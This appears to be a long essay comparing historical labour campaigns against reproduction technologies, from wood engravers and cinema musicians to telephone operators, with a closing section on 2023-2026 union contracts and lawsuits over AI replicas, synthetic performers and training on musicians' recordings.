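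In the late 1870s Scribner's began to publish engravings by the "new school", a group including Timothy Cole that tried to make prints look exactly like the originals. Cole's version of a Leonardo drawing reproduced the texture of the chalk and the stains and tears in the paper. In the Atlantic Monthly in June 1879, Linton argued that an engraver should translate a picture into another medium, as an artist would, and that the new school was merely copying. He called Cole's portrait of Ralph Waldo Emerson "one undistinguishable mess of meaningless dots and lines". The engraver Frederick Juengling replied that the new school sought "a perfect reproduction of the original".

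Linton also made a practical argument. In 1882 he warned, correctly, that new processes would supersede engravers who offered only manual skill. In 1886 Peter Aitken, whom Cole had taught, engraved a photograph of the Civil War general Joseph Hooker without losing any detail. Within a few years halftones were used for that kind of work at a fraction of the cost.

Linton's style might not have saved the trade. Wagner says the public and the artists wanted illustrations faithful to the original, and publishers wanted them fast and cheap. A more personal engraving would have been less faithful and no faster or cheaper. Even collectors, who might have been expected to value an engraver's personal style, preferred the new school.

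The Society of American Wood Engravers, founded in 1882 to establish engraving as a fine art, was the closest thing the new school had to an organisation. Its members supplied every print in an exhibition at New York's Grolier Club in 1886, and it published a book of their work the next year. The Century, as Scribner's was now called, sent Cole to Europe in 1883 to engrave old master paintings, and he stayed until 1910. By the early 1890s the magazine was having him sign proofs to help pay for his stay. So there was only a small market for handmade copies as art. Cole received honours when he came home but found little work, and by the time he died in 1931 people were calling him "the last of the wood engravers".

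Neither Linton nor the society pressured the publishers who were buying halftones, and there is little sign that engravers went on strike over them. Engravers might have had some leverage, because early halftone plates needed skilled handwork to burnish the areas that should print darkest and cut out the whites, much as an engraver would on wood. Harper's kept Merrill on to do this, and a British trade annual named him among the finest halftone engravers in the United States. But the engravers with the most leverage still had jobs, so they probably had the least reason to fight, though Merrill found the new work dull and missed the company of the old shop.

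In 1900 the United States still had 145 wood engraving firms, mostly serving advertisers and catalogue publishers, but they had much less work to give out. Engravers with good training in fine art often turned to painting or etching, while those without it had to look for jobs outside the arts, and a few of these, including some very skilled ones, never found steady work.

### Illustrators gained first and lost later

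Photographic reproduction ruined engravers but helped illustrators, whose drawings no longer had to pass through somebody else's hands before reaching the page. In 1890, Cooper Union replaced its wood engraving classes with classes in pen-and-ink drawing for photographic reproduction. The women who had graduated as engravers a few years earlier were about to lose their market. Some engravers switched to illustration in mid-career. Alice Barber Stephens engraved commercially for about twenty years, became a book and magazine illustrator in the 1890s, and worked as one for another thirty.

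A halftone plate could reproduce a photograph as easily as a drawing, so illustrators kept their work only as long as editors and advertisers preferred drawings. Colour gave them an advantage for a time. The film magazine Photoplay, founded in 1911, was famous for its painted cover portraits of stars by artists such as Rolf Armstrong and Earl Christy. By 1937, after colour photography had improved, it was using photographs, according to The Pop History Dig.

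Photographs also took advertising work from illustrators, but the timing and speed are harder to establish than for engraving, and one magazine's covers are a poor guide to its advertising pages. Illustrators do not appear to have organised anything against photography on the scale of the AFM's robot advertisements, though some of their successors have sued AI companies. One likely reason for the weaker resistance to photography is that illustrators lost work one assignment at a time and could still hope for the next, whereas a cinema orchestra was dismissed all at once.

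### Film actors and the change to sound

Sound film disrupted the career of Norma Talmadge, one of the stars Earl Christy painted. Photoplay's December 1929 cover story called the microphone "The Terror of The Studios". Film historians have long repeated stories of sound ending silent stars' careers, but these stories prove little, because film careers often end suddenly for other reasons.

In *What's Wrong with the Way I Talk?*, the economist Hanssen (2020) tested whether sound ended actors' careers, using the film appearances of nearly 10,000 actors from 1920 to 1940. The study compares hazard rates, meaning the chance that an actor who is still working will see their film career end at a given point, across the silent years, the change to sound and a decade of talking pictures. The silent years show how many careers would have ended anyway, so the comparison avoids attributing every career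 that ended around 1929 to sound.

Careers ended more often during the transition to sound, for minor actors as well as stars. In a conference version of the paper, Hanssen put the rate in the silent era 30 to 50 per cent below the rate during the transition, which means the risk of a career ending rose to between about 1.4 times and twice its earlier level.

The risk stayed high in the sound era, only 10 per cent lower than during the transition and well above its silent-era level. If sound had only weeded out actors with unsuitable voices, the risk should have fallen back once they had gone. Sound may have shortened film careers in general, perhaps because stage actors could now compete for parts. The Depression may also have contributed, as may a flood of newcomers in small roles, many of whom would have had short careers.

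There were certainly more newcomers. Hanssen estimates that feature films employed considerably more actors once they had sound, partly because sound increased the demand for films. Actors therefore had a very different experience from theatre musicians, most of whose jobs disappeared for good. However, the actors in sound films were not always the ones who had worked in silent films.

This probably helps to explain why silent actors did not campaign against sound. Thousands of cinema musicians lost their jobs to it, whereas an actor whom the studios stopped hiring was replaced by another actor, and a union representing both would have struggled to take a side. The MU later had a similar difficulty with its synthesizer players.

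Film credits show who appeared on screen, but not why an actor stopped appearing. The actor may have retired, died, or gone back to the stage. A rise in the number of people cast also doesn't show what they earned, because ten people hired for a day each raise the total more than one person on a year's contract.

### What happened to telephone operators

Finding out what became of displaced workers requires following the same people into their next jobs. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2020) does this for American telephone operators, who connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Operators were not artists, but the study distinguishes people who already have the job when the machine arrives from people who would have taken it later, two groups that arguments about automation often treat as one.

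Almost all operators were young, white, American-born women. In 1920 operating was the most common job in the country for such women under 20. Between 1920 and 1940 the telephone company AT&T replaced manual switching with dialling, one city at a time, in exchanges that served more than half of the national network. It did so mainly because manual operation was becoming too complicated in large markets, not because of wages or a shortage of workers. The economists dated the conversions from company archives and thousands of local newspaper articles. They concentrated on 2,846 cities with no more than 100,000 people, 261 of which had converted by 1940.

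To study later generations, they compared young women in each city before and after its conversion with those in similar cities that had not converted. The cities had followed similar trends until then, so any later difference was probably due to the machines. The number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators fell immediately and permanently by 50 to 80 per cent. These jobs had made up only about 2 per cent of employment in that age group, but because operators came and went quickly, the machines may have eliminated a first job for as many as 10 to 15 per cent of the young women in the largest cohorts.

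Even so, the share of young women in work did not fall. More of them became typists, secretaries and restaurant workers, at similar or slightly lower wages. Newspaper advertisements for these jobs also increased after conversions, which suggests that other employers had work for the women the telephone company no longer hired. But in cities that depended heavily on manufacturing, and in places where the Depression had left little demand for workers of any kind, the loss of operators' jobs seems to have outweighed the growth in other work.

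Women who were already operators were much harder to follow from one census to the next, because most women changed their surname when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross linked women's names before and after marriage using family trees that members of the public had entered on the genealogy website FamilySearch. They weighted the records because some kinds of families are more likely to research their ancestors. They then compared operators in 1920 and 1930 with very similar working women, matched on age, race, place of birth, marital status, children and neighbourhood, to see where each was ten years later.

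Operators in cities that converted were less likely to be employed, and those who were had more often moved to lower-paying occupations. Some found other jobs in the telephone industry, while others, especially older women, left the workforce. The average effect was limited because many would have stopped working anyway as they grew older. Women who had planned a career as operators lost the most, and few other jobs offered women a career.

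### What the census could show about artists

The engravers' history looks broadly similar. Students who reached Cooper Union after 1890 learned to draw for the new plates, while many who had spent years learning to engrave were left with a skill that few publishers wanted. Growth in other work did the most to help newcomers in both trades. It would have helped the theatre musicians less, because they were looking for new jobs as the Depression made them scarce.

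Linked census records could test that impression, which now rests heavily on people who left records of themselves. Merrill's papers are in the Boston Public Library, and Cole's relatives wrote a book about him. The engravers who drifted from place to place left far less behind, but a census would count them too if an enumerator found them.

The comparison that worked for telephones would be difficult to repeat for artists, though. Dialling replaced operators one city at a time, but a halftone in a New York magazine could immediately take work from an engraver in Boston or Chicago, so there were no unaffected cities to compare. The engraving trade was also small for statistical analysis, with several hundred people spread over a handful of cities. By comparison, about one in fifty employed American women was a telephone operator.

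Occupations are also a crude measure of artistic work. Many artists support themselves with another job, and an illustrator who loses half her commissions in a decade may still give her occupation as illustrator. A linked record might miss even a complete change in someone's daily work. Merrill could have called himself an engraver both in 1890, when he was cutting pictures into boxwood, and in 1900, when he was touching up the plates that had replaced wood engravings.

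## Which factors separate the campaigns that gained something from those that did not

Hiram Merrill kept his job at Harper's because early halftone plates still needed retouching by an engraver, but he and the other retouchers do not seem to have used this leverage to bargain. Petrillo's musicians had similar leverage over the record companies and used it to win a payment on every record. Whether workers had such leverage is one of seven conditions that might explain why some campaigns gained more than others.

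Legal title to the copy means that the workers, or an ally, could lawfully charge for the copy or forbid its use. Leakage is low when producers could not easily get the withheld work done elsewhere. The cost gap is how much cheaper the machine was than meeting the workers' demands, so it depends partly on how much they asked for. The other three conditions are the audience's sympathies, the workers' unity and the stance of courts and governments. The entries below are rough judgements, and a dash means nobody withheld work that could have leaked. Silent-film actors are left out because they ran no campaign.

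| Campaign | Control point | Legal title | Leakage | Cost gap | Audience | Unity | State | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American composers, 1906–09 | Weak | None at first | – | Small | Indifferent | Fairly high | Courts against, Congress for | Changed terms: royalty |
| AFM recording bans, 1942–44 and 1948 | Strong | None | Low, then rising | Small | Against | High | Divided, then hostile | Changed terms: fund |
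| SAG strike, 1960 | Strong | None | Low | Small | Unknown | High until the deal | No part | Changed terms: residuals |
| British needletime, 1946–88 | Strong | Record companies held it | Low until pirate radio | Large | Against by the 1960s | High, then split | Tolerant until the 1980s | Delay and changed terms |
| American theatre musicians, 1928–31 | Weak, mostly unused | None | – | Large | Mildly for | Split on tactics | Little part | Nothing, apart from short local delays |
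| Japanese film narrators, 1929–35 | Weak | None | Unclear | Mixed | For | Low | Unclear | Nothing, apart from severance pay |
| Wood engravers, 1880s–90s | Weak, unused | None | – | Large | Mildly for | Low | No part | Nothing |
| French painters, 1862 | None | None | – | Large | Against | Low | Courts against | Nothing |
| British library music embargo, 1965–78 | Weak | None | High | Large | Indifferent | Low | No part | Nothing |
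| Synthesizer motion, 1982 | None | None | – | Large | Unknown | Low | No part | Nothing |

Producers eventually paid in the first four cases. In three of them, the workers held something producers could not easily replace, and at first producers could get little of the withheld work elsewhere. In the other case, composers such as Sousa had nothing to withhold, because any company could buy their sheet music and make a piano roll from it. They got their royalty because Congress wrote it into law. Nobody in the table gained a payment through public support alone.

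The public mostly sympathized with the workers who lost. People liked cinema orchestras, Japanese audiences loved silent-film narrators and magazine readers complained about halftones, but producers replaced the workers in all three cases. Petrillo won his fund even though most Americans wanted the government to stop him. Public support did help when it affected ticket sales. Japanese studios kept making silent films for years partly because people paid to see them narrated. Coupons for the Music Defense League did not reduce theatre owners' income.

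The size of the demand seems to have mattered more. Sound cost a large American theatre less than half as much as an orchestra, so owners had a strong reason to refuse. The fee that Decca accepted in 1943 was under 1 per cent of the price of a 35-cent record and 2.5 per cent of the price of a two-dollar one. Needletime doesn't fit this pattern, since an orchestra costs far more than a record. But the BBC was funded by a household licence fee and saw employing musicians as part of its job. Commercial stations relied on advertising and were challenging the system within seven years of opening.

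The effects of unity and legal title are harder to judge. The AFM could expel anyone who broke the 1942 ban, so its unity came partly from its power over musicians' jobs. Neither the AFM nor SAG had legal title to the copies. They got by contract what composers had got by statute, and a new statute in 1947 was enough to make the musicians' fund unlawful.

### The same union in 1930 and 1942

The AFM's two national campaigns are the most useful pair to compare, because the union, the grievance and even the phrase "canned music" were the same. The advertising of 1929 to 1931 did not save the orchestras, whereas the refusal to record from 1942 to 1944 won a payment. Withholding labour may not be the only reason the second campaign did better, because much else had changed by then, mostly in Petrillo's favour.

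Petrillo was dealing with record companies, which needed musicians for every new hit, whereas a theatre could open without them once it had sound equipment. He also had much firmer control over the players. Weber had feared that film companies would offer annual salaries to musicians who left the union. According to Leiter, Petrillo closed off that possibility before he acted. He took the solo instrumentalists away from a rival union, the American Guild of Musical Artists, and then unionised the Boston Symphony, the last important non-union orchestra. The Symphony could not stay solvent without radio and recording work, and the union relaxed its hiring rules to get an agreement.

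After that, a musician who recorded during a ban risked being expelled and losing the right to play in the unionised hotels, dance halls and theatres where most professionals earned their living. NAB (1948), a bulletin of the American broadcasters' trade association, reports that a congressional committee asked why the companies did not hire non-members. James Murray of RCA Victor answered that the union had "a monopoly of the competent musicians in this country".

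The economy had also recovered by 1942. According to Leiter, the union's membership fell from 146,326 in 1929 to 101,111 in 1934, then rose again. The end of Prohibition in 1933 reopened bars and nightclubs that hired bands. In 1942 most members could therefore stop recording and still earn a living, whereas theatre musicians in 1930 could only have gone on strike from jobs they were already losing.

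The law had also changed. In 1928, Chicago theatre managers sought injunctions against a musicians' strike. The Norris-LaGuardia Act of 1932 barred federal courts from issuing most injunctions in labour disputes, and Mars notes that the Justice Department's suit against the recording ban failed because of the Act.

The union also changed its demand, from the return of the orchestras under Weber to money under Petrillo. The theatre jobs never came back, so by that measure both men failed.

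A recording ban in 1929 would have depended most on the musicians who were gaining the most from sound film. Pessimists Archive's *When Hollywood Union Members Embraced Artificial Music* quotes a newspaper report from that year that Los Angeles musicians were earning "concert artists' wages" for the first time in their lives. The union limited them to nine hours of recording a week, apparently because it feared that prosperous members would lose interest in collective bargaining. But when Weber finally threatened a ban in 1937, the radio networks agreed within months to spend more on musicians.

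I suspect no ban could have kept the orchestras employed, because replacing them saved too much money, but film studios might have paid a small royalty like the one the New York local proposed in 1929.

### How leakage undid the library music embargo

A control point helps workers only to the extent that they can stop the work from going elsewhere. In 1942 the British union helped the AFM do this by keeping its members' records from being exported to America. When Martin Block, a disc jockey at the New York station WNEW, played British records of American tunes that a friend in England had sent him, the AFM briefly struck the station until he agreed to stop.

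The MU never managed anything like this with library music. Its general secretary, Hardie Ratcliffe, had told London members in 1954 that producers could always find a foreign band "which does not care what the recording is for". Buyers cared just as little who was playing, and Roy describes anonymity as part of library music from the start. Someone who wanted a Heifetz record would not accept another violinist, but a television producer who needed thirty seconds of suspense could use any competent orchestra, and those in Cologne and Munich were cheaper.

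The union also weakened its embargo by making exceptions. It let television companies build music libraries, so the Standard Music Library, launched in 1968 by London Weekend Television and a publisher, had less trouble recording in London than the traditional publishers did. London members later called the 1975 agreement with ATV a "loophole" and used it to argue for lifting the embargo altogether.

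Leakage also weakened unity among the members, because those who obeyed the embargo lost the most money. Basil Tschaikov, who chaired the London branch, said in 1970 that its members had lost substantial sums by supporting the union. The AFM also faced leakage in the 1950s, when American television producers turned to overseas music libraries to avoid its 5 per cent payment. The AFM's control had been strongest in wartime, when few recordings could cross the Atlantic.

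### Rival readings of the record

In *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016), Calestous Juma, a Harvard scholar of innovation policy, compared nine cases, from coffee and margarine to recorded sound and genetically engineered salmon, to explain why people resist new technologies. According to *Enemies of Innovation*, a review of the book, Juma thought these disputes came from a tension between the need to innovate and the pressure to preserve "continuity, social order and stability". People argue about morals, health and safety, often sincerely, while worries about their livelihoods go unacknowledged.

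That describes the AFM's robot advertisements well, since the union used them to mourn art on behalf of people who needed wages. It also explains why Sousa could worry about lullabies and royalties in the same essay. Musicians got both an income and an identity from their trade, and sound film threatened both.

Juma is less helpful on what the musicians lost and why some of them won. Technology Liberation Front, a blog that favours light regulation, quotes his view that much of the concern comes from a "perception of loss, not necessarily by concrete evidence of loss", but theatre musicians had plenty of concrete evidence. A shared fear of loss also doesn't explain why Weber got nothing and Petrillo got a fund. Some of the resisters Juma describes were powerful industries, such as the American dairy farmers who persuaded five states to require margarine to be dyed pink. Few musicians had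 that much influence over legislators.

Juma (2016) points out in *Innovation and Its Discontents* that governments sometimes ban new technologies outright. None of the campaigns in the table won such a ban. The nearest thing to one was a Canadian rule forbidding radio stations to play records in the evening, which Leiter says pleased the AFM. A Cato Institute review criticises Juma for not explaining why people who benefit from an innovation also oppose it. The creative cases were nearly the opposite, because most of the public gained from records and sound film and did little to resist them.

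A second group of writers holds that each panic passes and art adapts. Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about past scares over technology, argues that the AFM wasted what would now be $9 million on "protesting the inevitable". *When the Studio Lets the Algorithm In* (Hayward, 2026) retells the group's favourite example, in which the painter Paul Delaroche supposedly declared painting dead in 1839 after seeing an early photograph. Painters then moved away from exact likeness towards Impressionism, and Degas borrowed his cropped compositions from photography.

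This account describes what happened to painting better than what happened to painters. Monet did not exhibit *Impression, Sunrise* until 1874, when a portrait painter who was forty when photography was announced in 1839 would have been seventy-five. The argument also assumes that the terms on which a technology arrives are as inevitable as the technology. Piano rolls were going to spread whatever Congress did, but Congress chose to set a two-cent royalty. Even the spread of recorded music looked less certain at the time. Pons and colleagues note that American broadcasters feared records would drive listeners away, and that networks often refused to play them. Hayward does not expect the photography story to repeat itself automatically, because the camera did not learn from painters' work, whereas companies have trained music generators on recordings without the musicians' consent.

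Labour writers emphasise what organised workers won. The historian Michael James Roberts, cited in David Turner's Real Life essay *Stars and Strikes*, sees the AFM's fund as an early case of making employers rather than workers bear the social cost of labour-saving machines. Roberts says similar arrangements then spread to mining, steel and car-making. The union's record royalties also grew with the industry, from $1.76 million in 1946 to about $2 million in 1947, according to Time's *The Pied Piper of Chi*. In Britain, Scottish Left Review's *Music lessons for the movement?* says needletime underpinned the recording industry's labour relations for over fifty years.

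The labour reading explains the difference between 1930 and 1942 better than the other two, but organised workers also failed. A national union's library embargo failed, as did the 1937 pickets run by the AFM's New York local. Composers, meanwhile, won their royalty without a strike. The labour reading can also make the AFM sound more inclusive than it was. Turner himself points out that the union favoured players who could read music, which kept out many Black blues musicians and white country musicians, and that it lost influence when the record industry turned to rhythm and blues and country.

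### The limits of comparing cases

Ten cases are too few to separate the effects of seven conditions. Even if each condition could only be present or absent, there would be 128 combinations, and ten cases can cover at most ten. The cases are also not independent. Two unions account for half of the cases, and British record companies tolerated needletime partly because they had watched what the AFM did in America.

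The table also over-represents campaigns that left good records. Leiter could read the AFM's newspaper from beginning to end, and historians of the MU have its minute books. Roy warns that those minutes reflect the union's own view. Even the 1978 settlement came largely out of social meetings that the minutes barely describe. A small group of engravers or illustrators who quietly sought better terms from one publisher would probably not appear in any history, whether they won or lost.

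Hindsight affects the scores, because the AFM's control point looks strong and the MU's weak once one knows who won. This was less clear at the time. According to Mars, the record companies thought Petrillo was bluffing and that the government would stop him. In August 1965 the Daily Mail predicted that the money going to Continental musicians would soon bring the library dispute to a head, but the embargo lasted another 13 years. A fairer test would have someone score each case using only documents written before the outcome.

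Historians also disagree about the facts used to score a campaign. Anyone relying on Richard Witts's account of the synthesizer dispute would have recorded a national campaign when there was only a branch motion. Cloonan also found that Witts's needletime figures differed from those in the BBC's files.

Nobody knows what would have happened without each campaign. Leiter thought the Music Defense League slowed the loss of theatre jobs a little, but he had no similar country without a League to compare with. Canada's evening restriction on records might offer a better comparison. If Canadian stations kept more musicians than similar American stations just across the border, the restriction probably helped.

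These problems least affect conclusions that a factor is unnecessary or insufficient. One case is enough to show that a campaign can succeed against public opinion, and another shows that three million supporters can be too few. Only three cases support the claim that campaigns win payment when they hold a control point with little leakage, so it is only a reasonable expectation.

### Withholding labour and withholding data

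The AFM's success depended on its members refusing to make new records, and AI may have changed how well that tactic works. The media scholar Tim Anderson told Chung that musicians control the output when they play live, and give up that control the minute they make a record. Petrillo's members had already lost control of their old records this way.

That worked because old records went out of fashion. Murray admitted in 1948 that the large companies had built up big stocks before the second ban, but said they could not have recorded "the popular music of tomorrow". He said small companies, which had no such stocks, faced "immediate starvation and quick death".

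An AI developer may already have the recordings it needs. Suno trained its system on tens of millions of recordings, and the system could keep producing new songs even if every musician in the country stopped recording. *Your Music, AI, and the Machine Unlearning Research Hub*, published by The Trichordist, a site that campaigns for artists' rights, compares training to baking a cake, because nobody can take the eggs back out afterwards. Researchers are working on ways to remove the influence of particular material from a trained system, but musicians cannot yet count on them. Individual musicians also matter less to a developer than Heifetz did to RCA Victor, which noticed when he left, because one missing violinist would hardly be noticed among millions of tracks.

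Musicians today, or whoever owns their recordings, may have rights in work they have already made. The courts told Paul Whiteman in 1940 that his rights ended when the record was sold. If courts now decide that training AI requires a licence, developers will owe money for copies they made years ago, and owners will not need to strike to collect it. Vázquez (2025), a law professor who worked for Virgin Music in the 1990s, finds some encouragement in the history of file-sharing, which gave way to licensed streaming.

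But record companies own many of the recordings, as they did under needletime, so the money may not reach the players. The law firm Venable (2026) considers attribution the unsolved problem, because nobody knows how to divide the payment when many works influence one generated song. Jacques and Flynn propose an AI-royalty fund in *Protecting Human Creativity in AI-Generated Music*. The musicians' trust fund of 1948 avoided the attribution problem by spending its money on live concerts, without working out whose records had displaced whom. It also set recording musicians against other musicians, and a new fund could do the same.

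Performers may also be able to refuse a digital replica. A producer who wants a particular singer's voice cannot substitute somebody else's, so that singer has the kind of power Heifetz had. Venable expects artists' consent to become non-negotiable when a user asks for a specific artist, voice or style. This mostly helps people whose names sell. It does much less against a synthetic performer, a computer-made character that copies no identifiable person. The company Particle6 presented one, Tilly Norwood, at the Zurich Film Festival in 2025 (Woodbridge and O'Hare, *Dream Machine*, 2026). SAG-AFTRA objected that the training material came from "countless professional performers". If so, no single performer could have stopped it by refusing.

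Finally, developers will need new material if they want their systems to keep up with changing taste. Murray's point about tomorrow's music therefore applies to them too, though less strongly, since they can mix old styles indefinitely. They may need only a modest supply of new recordings, which they could buy from a minority of willing musicians, much as library publishers bought sessions in Cologne. A joint refusal would also be hard to organise, because competition law can prevent self-employed musicians from bargaining together. Hayward supports an American bill, the Protect Working Musicians Act, that would let them do so. Few musicians' organisations are attempting an outright refusal. *A safe, responsible and profitable ecosystem of music* (Campos Valverde and Kaye, 2026) found that unions and trade bodies were mainly looking for a compromise between the companies promoting generative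 AI and its firmest opponents.

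## Strikes, contracts and lawsuits over generative AI, 2023 to 2026

Hollywood's writers and actors got a compromise over AI by going on strike. The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the screenwriters' union, stopped work on 2 May 2023. SAG-AFTRA, the union of screen actors and broadcast performers, followed on 14 July, and both groups were on strike at the same time for the first time since 1960. The writers struck for 148 days and the actors for 118. Both unions also wanted more money from streaming, so AI was only one reason for the strikes.

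Most illustrators and novelists have no employer to strike against, so they have gone to court or tried to keep their work away from AI companies. Musicians have a union that bargains with record companies, but it has no contract with the companies that build music generators.

### The settlements of 2023

Under the writers' settlement, studios could use AI but could not use it to reduce a writer's credit. AI-generated text did not count as "literary material", the contract's term for writing that earns credit and rights. Studios had to disclose any AI-generated text they gave a writer, and they could not require writers to use AI. The two sides did not agree on whether studios could train AI on scripts, and the guild only reserved the right to object.

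The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, lists informed consent and payment for digital replicas of performers, living or dead, among its gains of 2023. Producers also needed an actor's consent to use the actor's name and features in a prompt if the resulting character would have recognisably the same eyes, ears, nose or mouth. If a synthetic performer resembled nobody in particular, the producer only had to notify the union and bargain.

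### Digital replicas in the 2026 actors' contract

Neither the WGA nor SAG-AFTRA struck in 2026. WGA members ratified a new contract on 24 April, and SAG-AFTRA members followed on 4 June, with 91.42 per cent of ballots in favour (SAG-AFTRA, *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension*, 2026). But only about 19 per cent of eligible SAG-AFTRA members voted (Dalton, *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*, 2026), so about 17 per cent of eligible members voted yes, compared with about 30 per cent in 2023, when the majority was smaller but turnout was twice as high. Dalton describes the talks as free of drama and the result as widely expected, so many members may have seen no need to vote.

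Both contracts last four years instead of the usual three. The studios proposed the longer term to the actors for stability, and SAG-AFTRA says it agreed only once the studios had made the extra year worthwhile. The drawback for actors is that they will work under the 2026 AI terms until mid-2030.

The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) describes the agreement's AI clauses, four of which tighten rules that actors already had.

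| What the producer does | Earlier rule | Rule in the 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Builds a replica from the film's own footage, without scanning the actor | Did not mention this case explicitly | The actor has the same protections as after a scan |
| Alters a performance digitally without asking | Allowed if the change fits how the work was "scripted, performed and/or recorded" | Only a script the actor had received by the last day of performing the scene counts |
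| Uses a replica that somebody else made | Needed consent and paid into benefit funds, but the fee was negotiable | Must also pay at least the minimum day rate, and residuals where a live performance would earn them |
| Uses a replica to dub the actor into another language | Needed no consent | Needs consent, for productions that start filming from July 2027 |

Without the rule about scripts, a studio could rewrite a scene after the actor had performed it and then claim that the altered performance matched the script.

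Producers also may not use a replica during a strike if the use needs consent and the actor could refuse to do the work in person. This protects the actors' power to stop production. Studios settled in 1960 partly because they could not make new films without actors, and a stock of replicas could have let them hold out longer. But a producer could presumably still finish a film during a strike by altering scenes the actors had already shot, and the agents' summary lists no equivalent rule for synthetic performers.

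The other clauses are narrower. Studios must limit who can see a replica. If they sell one, they remain responsible for how the buyer uses it unless the union approves the transfer. They may not use fingerprints or iris scans for purposes unrelated to the film, or show a child's replica nude. A producer must have a business reason for asking to scan someone, but does not automatically have to disclose it.

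### Synthetic performers and what the contract leaves to employers

The contract defines a synthetic performer, or "Synthetic", as a character that generative AI creates for a role no actor has been hired to play. The character must look like a real person but not be recognisable as any particular one, and it must not have a human voice. Producers accepted a principle "strongly favoring human performances" and declared that they do not intend to use a Synthetic in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. To use one, they must notify the union and bargain on a strict schedule. The union can take violations to arbitration and ask for more than an actor would have earned in the part.

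Neither side defined "significant additional value", according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*. But producers must show that a Synthetic would add value over both a live actor and a digital replica. SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, thinks the comparison with replicas greatly narrows the clause. If a stunt is too dangerous to film, for example, the union will ask why the producer can't use the replica of a member, who would have to consent and be paid. He says Synthetics and replicas can do almost the same things.

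That reasoning works well for stunts but is less certain when a producer wants to save money. The clause refers to value to the film, which suggests that a lower wage bill should not count, but an arbitrator might accept that the savings paid for better effects or more scenes. The MU's distinction in the 1980s between acceptable and unacceptable uses of synthesizers was hard to enforce because it too depended on motive, in that case the arranger's.

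Before the talks, observers expected the union to demand that any production using a synthetic performer pay a compensation fund what a member would have earned in the role. People in the industry called this the "Tilly Tax", after the synthetic performer Tilly Norwood. Studio sources told TheWrap that it was a nonstarter because their use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. A fixed payment would have let studios use synthetic performers at a known price. Under the agreed system, the price is unknown and Crabtree-Ireland expects the process to take about a month, a serious delay for a film with a crew and a sound stage booked. But the union has to bring each case and persuade an arbitrator, and the first few decisions will probably determine how effective the clause is.

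Employers kept most of their freedom over training. If a studio sells an outside company a licence to train a commercial, publicly available AI system on actors' performances, it must notify the union and, on request, discuss the licence, "including remuneration, if any". It does not have to agree to pay anything. The clause does not cover a studio that trains its own system or licenses performances to an affiliated company.

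SAG-AFTRA has since extended its approach to television animation. *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts* (Ray, October 2026) reports that members approved two four-year contracts with 94.5 per cent in favour. The contracts raise pay by 12.6 per cent over the term and strengthen AI protections.

### Video games, advertisements and singing

Video game performers struck for much longer than film actors, though their strike drew less attention. SAG-AFTRA began it on 26 July 2024 against large companies including Activision and Electronic Arts. Much of the dispute was about performers who supply a character's movements rather than its voice. The union said the companies' AI offer would leave some of them unprotected because the companies regarded recorded movement as data.

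The union suspended the strike on 11 June 2025, and about 95 per cent of voting members ratified the settlement the next month. The companies accepted consent and disclosure rules for digital replicas. Performers can also withdraw consent for new AI-generated material during a strike, a protection that film actors obtained a year later. Pay rose by about 15 per cent immediately, with further rises of 3 per cent a year.

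Some game work continued during the eleven-month strike. The strike did not cover many games that were already in production, and some companies gave roles to other actors. The union also allowed work on more than a hundred games whose developers had accepted its AI terms in interim agreements. This helped the union, because each agreement made it harder for the large companies to call the terms unworkable.

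Consent rules protect performers whose voices companies copy, but do little for the actors who would otherwise have got the work, as a dispute over *Fortnite* showed in May 2025. Epic Games, which makes the game, added a Darth Vader who spoke in an AI version of the voice of James Earl Jones, who had died the previous year. Jones's family had approved, but SAG-AFTRA filed a labour complaint because other actors had been earning money by matching his voice in games and the company had not bargained over replacing them.

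Advertisers accepted similar terms without a strike. Under the 2025 commercials contracts, they must give 48 hours' notice before a session to create or use a replica and get consent to a reasonably specific description of any new performance they generate with it, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025).

The record companies went further than the film studios later would. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. for Sound Recordings* (2025) summarises a contract with Warner, Sony, Universal and Disney, which 97.69 per cent of voting members approved (SAG-AFTRA, *Contract with Groundbreaking A.I. Protections and 26.3% Compounded Wage Increase Approved*). A label needs a singer's separate written consent for each project before it releases a track with a replica of the singer's voice. If it releases a purely synthetic vocal, it must pay streaming royalties into a fund "as though a human performer had voiced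 the track", a requirement very close to the Tilly Tax.

The labels may have agreed because the royalties are small compared with a film actor's salary. The payment requirement has the same weakness as every contract in this section because it binds only the companies that signed, so someone who generates a song on Suno and uploads it without a label owes the fund nothing.

### The musicians' lawsuit against their own employers

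The AFM is suing two of the companies that signed SAG-AFTRA's contract. In June 2024 Universal, Warner and other record companies sued Suno and Udio for training on their recordings without permission. They complained that the services were "replacing the work of human artists". Late in 2025 Universal and Warner settled with Udio, and Warner also settled with Suno, in deals that included licences for the labels' recordings. The AFM sued Universal and Warner on 5 June 2026, saying that neither had paid or credited the musicians on the recordings, as Music Business Worldwide's *Musicians union sues UMG and Warner Music* reported.

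The case depends on one clause in the Sound Recording Labor Agreement, the union's contract with the major labels. According to the American Federation of Musicians' *First Amended Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* (2026), which quotes the clause, a label that uses a recording made since January 1954 for a purpose outside the agreement must pay the musicians what they would have earned under whatever union agreement covers that purpose. When a pop record is used in an advertisement, for instance, the players should get the rate for an advertising session. The label must also tell the union which recordings it has licensed, who played on them and who received them.

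Warner answered that the clause can't produce a payment for AI. No union agreement sets a rate for AI training, so the clause "has nothing to point to", according to Complete Music Update's *Warner Music insists 'new use' clause in union agreement doesn't mean musicians* (2026). Warner added that the two sides were already bargaining over AI and that the union was trying to gain an advantage in those talks through the court.

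The AFM called this reading "nonsensical". According to Complete Music Update's *AFM insists 'new use' clause in its musicians agreement applies to AI* (2026), the union says a 1999 bargain let the companies reuse recordings for purposes nobody had thought of yet, provided they paid. It argues that if the clause covered only uses that already have a rate, the companies would get the most valuable new uses free. It also says that people stream AI-generated songs and put them in videos, and that rates exist for both uses.

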